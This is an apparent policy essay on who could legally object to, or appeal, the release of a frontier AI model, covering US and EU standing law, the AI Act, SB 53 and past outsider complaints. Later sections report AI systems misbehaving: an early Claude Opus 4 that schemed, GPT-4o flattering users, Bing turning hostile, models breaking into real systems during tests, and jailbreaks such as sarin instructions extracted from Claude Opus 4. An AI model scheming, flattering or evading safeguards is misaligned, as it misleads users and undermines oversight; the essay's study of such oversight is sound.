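Once a medicine is on sale, national governments and the European Commission can ask the EMA for a formal safety review. An outsider who wants a review has to persuade them or the agency's staff that it is needed. The agency's safety committee can hold a public hearing during a review. It held its first in 2017, on valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm unborn children, and heard from patients and families. The EU tightened its restrictions on the drug the next year.

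European regulators have sometimes acted faster than the FDA, even though outsiders have fewer formal rights in Europe. The EMA recommended suspending sibutramine in January 2010, nine months before the American withdrawal. In 2018, petitioners asked the FDA to warn patients that the sexual side effects of some antidepressants can persist after treatment ends. They approached regulators in the EU and Canada at the same time, and both took steps to warn patients, according to a court brief by Public Citizen (2024). The FDA still hadn't decided by May 2024, when a scientist behind the petition sued to force a decision.

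## Who would have standing against an AI release?

In the United States, Congress decides who may object before a federal agency, and it can open the process to anyone. Anyone can petition against a patent or an air permit, for example, while a trademark opponent has to show likely damage to an interest the statute protects. The Constitution separately limits who can sue in federal court, and Congress can't waive that limit. A law on model releases could therefore let anyone object and still leave most objectors unable to appeal in federal court if they lost.

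### The right to object and the right to appeal

In 2006 Consumer Watchdog, a California nonprofit, asked the US Patent and Trademark Office to reexamine a patent on human embryonic stem cell cultures held by the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation. It thought the patent burdened taxpayer-funded research. The law at the time let any third party request this kind of reexamination, take part in it and appeal the result. The office upheld the patent in amended form, and Consumer Watchdog appealed.

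In *Consumer Watchdog v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (2014), the Federal Circuit dismissed Consumer Watchdog's appeal without considering the patent. The group didn't work with stem cells, compete with the foundation or want a license, so the patent had done it no concrete harm. Its statutory right to appeal didn't change this, because Congress can relax some parts of the standing test but not the injury requirement, which the court called a "hard floor." The patent office also hadn't denied the group anything it was owed, because the law entitled it only to take part, not to win.

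The same court later allowed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, to defend a decision it had won at the patent office, which had cancelled parts of a patent on podcasting. The patent's owner had appealed, and the law firm Foley & Lardner explains that the foundation could answer the appeal without standing because only the side that brings an appeal needs it.

Together, these rulings would let a developer challenge every refused model release in court, but a nonprofit could almost never challenge an approval. Officials who disliked being overruled would therefore have a reason to approve releases.

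Lawmakers could partly get around this by giving objectors a legal right to information, such as the safety test results. The Federal Circuit contrasted Consumer Watchdog's case with suits under the Freedom of Information Act, where a person has a legal right to a record and suffers an injury if the government withholds it. If a release law created a similar right, a court could order the government to hand over the results, but it couldn't stop the model's release. More recent Supreme Court rulings also suggest that the objector would have to show some harmful consequence of not having the results.

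Challengers might also be able to sue in state court, because the constitutional limit on standing binds only federal courts. After the Supreme Court tightened the federal rules in 2021, the law firm BCLP expected some plaintiffs to take their cases to states with more lenient ones. A state that set up its own objection procedure could let more people appeal.

### Future, statistical and indirect harm

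To sue in federal court, a plaintiff has to show that they have been or are likely to be injured, that the defendant's conduct caused or will cause the injury, and that a ruling would probably fix or prevent it. Lawyers call these requirements injury in fact, causation and redressability. They are easy to meet when the government orders the plaintiff to do something, but objectors to a model release would usually be complaining that the government had allowed a developer to release a model that might help a stranger harm them.

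In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on the surveillance of foreigners abroad. They argued that the government would probably intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Court required a harm that was "certainly impending" and found that the harm they feared depended on five uncertain steps. The government would have to target those contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and intercept ones that included the plaintiffs. The Court was reluctant to guess what independent people would decide at each step.

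Some of the plaintiffs had changed how they worked, for instance by avoiding phone calls and planning trips to meet people in person. The Court refused to count those costs, because otherwise anyone could gain standing "for the price of a plane ticket" as long as their fear was reasonable.

A footnote in *Clapper* softens the rule. The Court acknowledged that it had sometimes found standing where a "substantial risk" of harm leads people to spend money avoiding it. Its example was the dispute over Monsanto's engineered alfalfa, in which conventional growers had standing without proof that the gene had reached their crops, because they would have to pay for testing and protection. Mank (2012), in *Standing in Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, suggested that plaintiffs could use the ruling when they can show a plausible economic loss but cannot easily prove environmental harm. *Clapper*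 narrowed that opening a year later by counting protective spending only if the risk behind it is serious enough.

Standing is even harder to establish when the harm is statistical. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules on logging in national forests. One of them, the Sierra Club, had more than 700,000 members, so some of them would almost certainly visit the affected land. The Supreme Court said that wasn't enough and the groups had to identify a particular member who would suffer. Three years earlier, a federal appeals court in Washington had let a group challenge exemptions for an ozone-depleting pesticide on evidence that two to four of its roughly half a million members would develop skin cancer as a result. It is uncertain how much of that court's reasoning survives *Summers*.

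In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses had standing. Another 6,332 had the same false alert in their files but couldn't sue over it, because nobody outside the company had seen it. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the Court compared the alerts to defamation, which requires someone to publish the false statement. The Court added that a risk of future harm can support a request for an order to prevent it, if the risk is imminent and substantial enough, but can't by itself support a claim for damages.

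In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion tried to rely on indirect harm before the U.S. Supreme Court. The FDA had loosened its restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors didn't prescribe it, but they argued that they would have to treat more patients with complications. All nine justices ruled against them. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an emergency room doctor can't sue over a higher speed limit just because more crash victims may arrive. Harm that passes through other people's choices can support standing, but only if those choices are predictable and the chain of events isn't too long.

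The medical associations in the case argued that they had standing because they had spent money studying the drug and petitioning the FDA. Kavanaugh answered that a group can't "spend its way into standing". He also rejected the argument that someone must be able to sue, and said some disputes belong to the political process.

These rules work especially badly for open-weight releases. Before the weights are out, an objector has to prove imminent and substantial harm, usually without much access to the model. After they are out, an order against the developer would come too late. A claim for damages has to wait until somebody suffers the harm.

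### The European Union's test

Standing is even harder to get in the EU's courts. The EU treaties let a person challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to the challenger. Direct concern means the decision changes the challenger's legal position and leaves those who apply it no real choice about how to do so. Individual concern, the bigger obstacle, was defined in a 1963 case about clementines.

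Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged the European Commission's refusal to let Germany suspend a customs duty on the fruit. The Court of Justice denied the company standing because anyone could start importing clementines. To have standing, Plaumann would have needed some feature that distinguished it from everyone else, much as if the Commission had addressed the decision to it by name.

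Under this test, the more people a decision harms, the less likely any of them is to have standing. In 1998 the Court denied standing to Greenpeace and local residents who challenged EU funding for two power stations in the Canary Islands. In 2021 it denied standing to families from several countries who wanted stronger climate laws, even though they argued that climate change harmed each of them in a different way. The EU relaxed the test in 2009 for some rules of general application, but approval of one company's model probably wouldn't qualify.

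Competitors have had more success in getting standing. In 1986 the Court let French fertilizer makers challenge a decision on cheap gas for their Dutch rivals, because they had taken part in the Commission's investigation and the decision could seriously affect their position in the market.

Objectors can sometimes get around the test. An environmental group that asks the Commission to review the approval of a genetically modified crop can challenge the reply in court because the Commission addressed it to the group. A law on model releases could include a similar review procedure. The AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the Commission's AI Office, but being able to complain does not entitle them to sue.

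### Ten possible objectors

The table assumes that an authority in the United States or the EU has formally approved a release and that the objector wants a court to overturn the approval. Neither jurisdiction formally approves releases today, so the entries are estimates based on existing cases.

| Possible objector | Most plausible injury | US federal court | EU courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People named or depicted in outputs | False or sexual content about them | Likely once others have seen the content, but hard before release | Unlikely, since a model could depict anyone |
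| Operators of systems the model could attack | A break-in, or the cost of preventing one | Possible with evidence of a specific weakness | Unlikely if many operators face the same risk |
| Business customers | Losing a product they rely on | Often, though mainly against a restriction or withdrawal | Possible for a company in an unusual position |
| Independent evaluators | Denial of access or information that the law guarantees them | Only over that denial | Only against a refusal addressed to them |
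| Competitors | Lost sales | Usually, if the statute protects that interest | Possible if they took part and would lose heavily |
| Advocacy groups | Harm to at least one member | Only through that member | Rarely, outside special review procedures |
| State attorneys general | Damage to the state's own systems or budget | Possible | No special right |
| Foreign governments | Damage to their own systems | Possible in theory | Always for EU member states, rarely for others |
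| Company employees | Retaliation or lost pay | Against the employer, but not over the release | Unlikely |
| General public | A share of everyone's risk | No | No |

In a 2007 ruling on Massachusetts's suit over greenhouse gases, the Supreme Court said states deserved "special solicitude" in deciding whether they have standing, but it has given that idea little weight since. A state can't sue the federal government merely to protect its residents, so an attorney general would do better to cite harm to the state itself, such as an attack on a state hospital or the cost of securing the state's benefits system.

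An advocacy group needs at least one injured member to have standing. In the 1970s the Sierra Club lost a case over a planned ski resort because it hadn't claimed that any of its 78,000 members used the valley. The law firm Finnegan retells a story in which Justice White complained privately that a single member's walk there would have been enough. A group that opposed a model could recruit a hospital or a power company as a member, but its standing would then depend on the strength of that member's own claim.

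The people most likely to object to a release are often poorly placed to sue. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real disputes, ranging from exam grading to facial recognition. It uses well-documented cases, so the sample doesn't show how common each kind of dispute is. Individuals usually acted after an AI system had harmed them personally. Public-interest groups stepped in when a harm was spread across many people or hard to trace to its cause, and employees and professional bodies sometimes acted before any harm had occurred. Most objectors to a release would be worried about diffuse or future harm, and the groups that acted on such harm in these disputes have the weakest claims to standing.

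### A hospital network

Suppose a hospital network objects that a new model will help criminals break into its computers. It would have standing before an agency that admits any person, and probably also before one that requires an affected interest.

In federal court, the hospital network's case would at first resemble *Clapper*, because a criminal would have to get access to the model, get around its safeguards, choose this network as a target and succeed where an attack without the model would have failed. A claim that the hospitals would have to treat more victims of attacks on other people would fail for the same reason as the doctors' claim about mifepristone. The threat to the network's own computers is a better basis for standing.

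Even a serious risk might not be enough for standing. Suppose each hospital has a 5 percent chance of a major cyberattack in a given year, and the release would raise it to 6 percent. Across roughly 6,000 American hospitals, that would mean about 60 extra attacks a year. Some hospitals would almost certainly suffer, but the added risk to any one of them would be only one percentage point. Even a hospital that was attacked would struggle to attribute the attack to the model, because five out of six attacks would have happened anyway. An association of hospitals couldn't easily rely on its members' combined risk, because *Summers* requires it to identify a particular member who would be harmed.

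The network would have a stronger case with specific evidence. For example, testers might have shown the model breaking into the patient-record software the network uses, and the software's maker might have no fix ready. The network could then argue that it must pay for extra monitoring or switch to another system, much as the alfalfa growers had to pay for testing. The developer would reply that pollen spreads without anyone's choice, while an attack requires a criminal's decision, and a court could reasonably side with either.

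Redressability could still defeat the claim. When Anthropic defended Fable 5, it said weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is true of the hospital's software, blocking one more model wouldn't make the network much safer. In the EU, the network would probably lack standing from the start, because thousands of other hospitals face the same danger.

### A biosecurity researcher

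Suppose a researcher with early access to a model bypasses its safeguards and shows that the model then gives beginners real help with a difficult step in producing a dangerous virus. No objector could bring more important evidence. But the researcher has no special injury, because a pandemic would threaten everyone.

A federal court would treat the researcher as a concerned bystander without standing, however good the experiment was. Finding a better plaintiff would be difficult. In the hospital example, an advocacy group could at least look for the operator with the most exposed software, but it is hard to think of anyone whom a pandemic threatens in a legally distinctive way. EU courts would also turn the researcher away.

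Whether the researcher could contest the release before an agency would depend entirely on how lawmakers wrote the rule. The researcher could take part under a rule that admitted any person, but not under one like the rule in American trademark law. If the agency approved the release anyway, the researcher could not take the challenge any further. If it refused the release and the developer appealed, the researcher could help defend the refusal, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did.

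### A rival developer

A rival developer could show injury more easily than either the hospital network or the researcher. It would lose customers to a better model, and the U.S. Supreme Court lists competitors among those often harmed by how the government treats a business. The rival doesn't have to show that the new model is dangerous to establish its injury.

A competitor would also have to pass the zone-of-interests test, which Rebecca Curtin failed in her trademark case. A law written to prevent cyberattacks and pandemics isn't obviously meant to protect a competitor's sales. But courts usually apply this test generously in suits against federal agencies, and Congress can write a broader right to sue into the law.

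In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), a radio station near Dubuque, Iowa, fought the Federal Communications Commission's decision to license a competitor. The Supreme Court held that harm to the station's profits was no reason to refuse the license but did give the station standing to appeal. It reasoned that a competitor might be the only one with enough at stake to point out the Commission's legal errors. Once in court, the competitor could argue on the public's behalf.

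The same arrangement has some appeal for AI because a rival developer has the engineers and computers to test a safety claim, and the money to see a case through. Amazon, whose report led to the Fable 5 suspension, builds its own models. But a rival will choose objections that help its sales. It has no reason to object to a dangerous model that takes no customers from it, and it may keep quiet about a flaw that its own model shares.

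### When everyone faces the same danger

American broadcasting law eventually gave standing to audiences as well as competitors. For decades, the Federal Communications Commission heard license challenges only from people with an economic injury or a complaint about signal interference. In the 1960s the United Church of Christ and two local residents opposed renewing the license of a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, because of its treatment of Black viewers. The Commission refused to admit them as parties. In 1966 a federal appeals court in Washington ordered it to let representatives of the audience take part, reasoning that the agency couldn't always be relied on to protect listeners alone. The station later lost its license.

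Unlike the church, an AI objector would have no audience that a court could identify, because the worst harms from a frontier model might reach people in other countries who had never used it.

Judges aren't well equipped to weigh the risk of a pandemic against the benefits of a new model, and voters can remove elected officials who make the wrong decision. These are reasonable arguments for keeping such disputes out of court, but they don't explain why an agency, which has experts and the power to order tests, should refuse to hear the researcher.

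### Four ways to let more people object

The simplest rule would let anyone with qualifying evidence object. The authority would check whether the objector's test was reproducible and concerned a danger listed in the law, regardless of what the objector stood to lose. A biosecurity researcher with such a test would qualify, but a person with only a general fear of AI would not.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people won't accept the power AI systems have over them just because the systems perform well, and that they also need accessible ways to challenge that power, impartial review and a real remedy. This is a further reason for broad access, but it concerns public acceptance and doesn't show that more objections would make releases safer. Requiring objectors to provide evidence also favors those who can afford to produce it. A patients' group with a valid concern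 but no laboratory would need a partner, and a rival of the developer could easily supply one, so the authority should require objectors to disclose who paid for their evidence.

Lawmakers could instead accredit objectors in advance. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can similarly name organizations with proven expertise as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. The organizations must be independent of the platforms and publish yearly reports, and they can lose their status if they do the job badly. The American court in the Jackson case also accepted that the Commission could choose which community representatives to hear and how many it needed.

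Accreditation would keep the number of objections manageable and let the authority vet people before showing them sensitive material. But it would also let the authority pick its own critics. Many groups with the skills to test frontier models depend on developers for access or income, so a strict independence rule might leave few candidates, while a loose one would admit groups that aren't independent. Accreditation would work better as a faster way to gain standing than as the only way, because an unknown researcher may be the one who finds the flaw.

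Nuclear licensing offers a third model, presumed standing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long presumed that people who live within about 50 miles of a power reactor have standing in its licensing case. They don't have to prove that an accident is likely or that it would reach their house, but they do have to raise at least one specific, supported objection to get a hearing.

A model has no location, so standing would have to depend on something other than physical distance. The authority could presume standing for operators of hospitals, power grids and water systems if they use software the model broke into during testing. The hospital network would then not have to address the argument about criminals' choices, at least before the agency. This presumption would not help with biological risks, because no group is closer to those risks than any other.

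The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decisions on who may take part in a proceeding also affect who can sue later. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to hear objections from Texas and a local landowner, Fasken, to a license for storing nuclear waste because neither had become a party to the Commission's proceeding. Texas had only sent comments, and the Commission had denied Fasken's request to join. If Congress used similar wording for model releases, an objector rejected by the agency would also find it much harder to challenge the approval in court.

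### A publicly funded objector

The last option is to pay someone to object on behalf of people who can't. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, tried this when it invited applications for new domain endings such as .health in 2012 and received 1,930.

ICANN allowed objections to new domain endings on four grounds, each with its own rule for standing. The operator of an existing ending or another applicant could object that a new one was confusingly similar. A trademark owner could object that an ending infringed its rights. An established institution could object on behalf of a community, such as a profession or an ethnic group. Anyone could object that an ending violated widely accepted standards of morality and public order, though a panel first quickly screened out frivolous complaints. Outside arbitration bodies appointed the experts who decided the cases, and the losing side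 paid the experts' fees.

ICANN also funded an Independent Objector, who could object on community and morality grounds without meeting the standing rules. The objector was supposed to act only in the interest of the public that uses the internet, and could object only to applications that someone had already publicly opposed. ICANN gave the job to Alain Pellet, a French professor of international law.

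Pellet filed 24 objections in 2013, many of them against domain endings related to health, and lost most of those that the experts decided. He won against applications for .hospital, .med and .charity, but none of those wins lasted. ICANN set aside the .med result after finding that the public comments behind the objection hadn't opposed the application. New panels reversed the other two, and all three endings exist today. The original .charity decisions had gone against one applicant and in favor of a competitor that had applied for the same word.

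That is a poor record, but it is weak evidence against having a public objector. Pellet had to show that a word such as "health" would offend international standards of public order or materially harm a whole community, and few applications could have failed that test. The reversals also had as much to do with inconsistent panels as with the objector. Pellet published his reasons for not objecting to some controversial applications. A later policy review recommended keeping the role but having more than one person available to fill it, in case of conflicts of interest.

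A public objector to model releases would have a clearer task if the grounds were technical, such as whether the safeguards pass a published test. The objector could take up the researcher's experiment, act for hospitals that don't know they are at risk, and continue with an objection after a rival had settled and withdrawn. It would need its own testers, access to the model before release, and a budget that neither the developers nor the approving authority controlled. If only one office could object, though, a government that wanted to avoid disputes could appoint someone unlikely to raise them.

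An objector admitted in any of these four ways could still be unable to appeal to a federal court. Congress could reduce this problem by creating an independent appeals board inside the executive branch, like the one that hears challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency's permits. The constitutional limits on standing don't apply to such a board, so it could hear the researcher's appeal as well as the developer's.

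## What would a window add to the routes outsiders already have?

In the European Union and a few American states, outsiders can already complain to officials about a frontier model, and in many more places they can try consumer, privacy or open-records law. These routes have led to some investigations and a few restrictions, but officials often don't have to respond. A window would add the most if, before a release, outsiders knew something useful that the developer and the government had missed.

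### Complaints and alerts under the EU's AI Act

A developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without permission, but it has to document the model. If the model carries "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer also has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

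Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organization complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale, if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. They don't have to show that they were harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it doesn't have to give them a ruling. This route also works poorly for complaints about models, because national authorities mostly supervise finished systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

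Article 89 lets downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, complain directly to the AI Office. They must identify the rule they think the developer broke and set out the facts. A software firm that built a medical assistant on a new model could complain, but a hospital that only bought the assistant couldn't. Downstream providers often know a model well, but they depend on its developer and may prefer to raise problems privately.

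A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and eventually order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but it doesn't have to do any of this. An outsider with worrying experimental results can write to the panel but can't require it to consider them.

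An alert could in principle come before a release. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so officials may hear about the model while it is still in training, but outsiders don't receive that notice.

### What California and New York let outsiders do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release.

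*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The law's main purpose is to gather evidence for later policy, so it does little to hold back a release in the meantime.

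Members of the public in California can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The definition is narrow, covering only catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 probably wouldn't have counted, since it had injured nobody and involved no deception by the model. The state also keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027, so someone who reports an incident may never learn what came of it.

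Only the state attorney general can enforce the safety duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who work on these risks can sue a company that retaliates against them for speaking up, but they can't sue over the release itself.

Outsiders have had some say over which models the law covers. The California Department of Technology took comments from anyone until June 1, 2026, and must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether people outside a company could verify that a model is covered. Objectors would also need to be able to verify this if there were a formal window.

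New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar disclosures and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Again, only the attorney general can seek penalties. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition was the provision most like a ground for contesting a release, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it.

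### What happened when outsiders tried

On March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. Much of the nonprofit's evidence came from OpenAI's own account of the model's dangers. The Commission could have asked a court for an order against the company, but it wasn't required to rule on the nonprofit's request. By July it had opened an investigation, with questions about data security and false statements about people. It didn't stop any release, and OpenAI later released several models more capable than GPT-4.

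Privacy complaints in Europe have had more effect. In June 2024 the Austrian group noyb complained in eleven countries about Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Eight days later Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish privacy regulator and delayed the European launch of its AI assistant, which arrived in March 2025. The complaints may not have been the only cause, because the regulator had already been pressing Meta about the plan.

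When Meta revived the training plan in 2025, a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block it. The court refused on May 23, four days before training was due to begin. Its preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate interest in using adults' public posts and that users had an adequate chance to opt out. Still, the association got a reasoned decision early enough that a ruling in its favor could have stopped the training. German law lets qualified consumer associations bring such cases without showing harm to themselves, but the US Constitution would not allow such suits in federal court.

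Italy's privacy regulator went further in January 2025. It ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, days after the consumer coalition Euroconsumers complained about DeepSeek's chatbot. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of R1, the model behind the chatbot, so people in Italy could still download and run them.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained under SB 53 in February 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had classed as high risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office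 would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the model stayed on sale. Even a successful complaint would probably have ended in a fine, the only penalty SB 53 sets.

Protect Democracy's suit over the federal review framework couldn't have stopped a release either, because it asked only for documents. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the government produced 132 pages in September, but described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. That month the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal authority, the names of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies joined GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement.

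The suit has still revealed some information, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny found that the earliest message clearing a partner is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework's own date. Officials were apparently deciding who could have early access before they had finished writing the rules. The only listed record about the government's legal authority is a draft executive order from May.

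Among these attempts, only the privacy complaints were followed by a delay or restriction on a product. The privacy regulators had clear legal powers over personal data, and no laboratory testing was needed to show that a company was collecting it. No comparable European or American law lets an outsider demand a ruling on whether a model makes cyberattacks or biological weapons too easy. Amazon's telephone call about Fable 5 led to the fastest and most drastic result, but few people could use that route.

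### Flaws that users found within days

Outsiders have repeatedly found faults in new models soon after getting access to them. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a Bing chatbot based on GPT-4 to a limited group of users. Within days they found that in long conversations it could become hostile or declare its love for them. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users quickly complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, and that it had no launch test specifically for flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to its measurements and released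 the update anyway.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with new protections against helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Soon afterward, Adam Gleave, who heads the safety group FAR.AI, reported that a colleague had gotten around the safeguards in six hours and obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making sarin, a nerve gas. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 also came within days of the launch.

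These are well-known examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often outsiders find a serious flaw that the developer didn't know about. Some of the flaws were minor, as Anthropic argued about the Fable 5 jailbreak. Millions of users, or a few skilled attackers, can also be expected to find something that a team of testers missed. The record shows that more people testing a model will find more faults, but nearly all of these people already had access to the model.

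Outside evaluators with early access can find problems while there is still time to act. Anthropic let Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed often enough to advise against releasing that version, even for use within Anthropic. Anthropic trained the model further before launch and published the advice. But Apollo could not have delayed the release if Anthropic had disagreed.

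### What METR learned from inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Its reviews offer a rare chance to compare what a developer tells the public with what that developer knows.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and kept a fuller version private. Using only the private version, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR the claim that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the private version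 also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have criticized its reasoning but couldn't have known about those examples.

In its second assessment, METR studied how much faster Anthropic's research had become, largely through the use of AI. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix dangers, and Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for such acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

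The public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

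In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

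The difference between 1.97 and "below two" is tiny. METR's own estimate is about two, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so METR didn't prove the public statement false. It did show that Anthropic had left out of the public version its own doubts, which could determine whether a safety rule applied.

Other outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means a future objector could quote METR's conclusion without being able to defend it.

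Outside review can also improve what a developer discloses. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines described in its updated review.

Preparing records for an outsider also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

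Anthropic's staff made that discovery themselves and might eventually have made it without METR. Still, a company that has to hand over its raw records has a strong reason to go through them carefully first. An objection window might have a similar effect if developers had to prepare an evidence file for it. A short public summary of the safety tests probably wouldn't, because developers could write one without rereading the transcripts.

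None of this work was an attempt to contest a release. METR was assessing models that Anthropic was already using, and there was no authority it could ask to rule on an adverse finding.

### Complaints as a cheap alarm

Political scientists have a well-known argument for relying on complaints. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why Congress seemed to spend so little effort checking on federal agencies, and distinguished two methods of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

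McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms. Patrols waste time on agencies doing nothing wrong and miss most violations, because inspectors see only a sample. With alarms, the people affected do much of the searching at their own expense, and officials can concentrate on cases that somebody cares about.

A release authority could never test a new model in every language, profession and piece of software in which people will use it. A bank's security team, for example, already knows which of its systems are old and fragile, while the authority would need months to find out.

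The argument works best for harms that people can see. At the turn of 2026, users of xAI's Grok chatbot were making sexual images of real women without their consent. The victims and the groups that supported them knew what had happened, and xAI restricted the feature in January after regulators in several countries had opened investigations or blocked the service. But they raised the alarm after women had already been harmed. A model that could help somebody start a pandemic might produce no visible victims until it was too late, so the authority would still have to inspect for such dangers itself.

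Alarms also have to be believable. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins (1994) concluded in *Learning from Oversight* that an official learns from an alarm only under certain conditions, for example if the person raising it shares the official's interests or stands to lose by lying. A rival developer's bare warning about a release is therefore weak evidence, but a reproducible test from the same rival is much stronger because the authority can run it without having to trust the rival.

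### Reasons and a second look

A window could be worth having even if outsiders rarely found anything new, because the authority would have to explain its decisions. Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unfavorable decisions more readily when the authority explains itself and lets them speak. Abiri recommends published timelines, short statements of reasons in plain language, and remedies that can correct the underlying rule as well as the individual decision.

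American release decisions offer almost none of this. The government gave no public reasons when it cleared GPT-5.6, and it gave Anthropic hardly any when it ordered Fable 5 offline. A written answer to objections would let outsiders see what standard officials used and whether they applied it to every company. It would help developers too.

Abiri admits that legal procedures can't create trust or make an unsafe system safe. The objectors to xAI's turbines in Memphis, for example, had a long hearing and still complained that the board had ignored the merits. People may resent a hearing that seems to be for show more than having no hearing at all.

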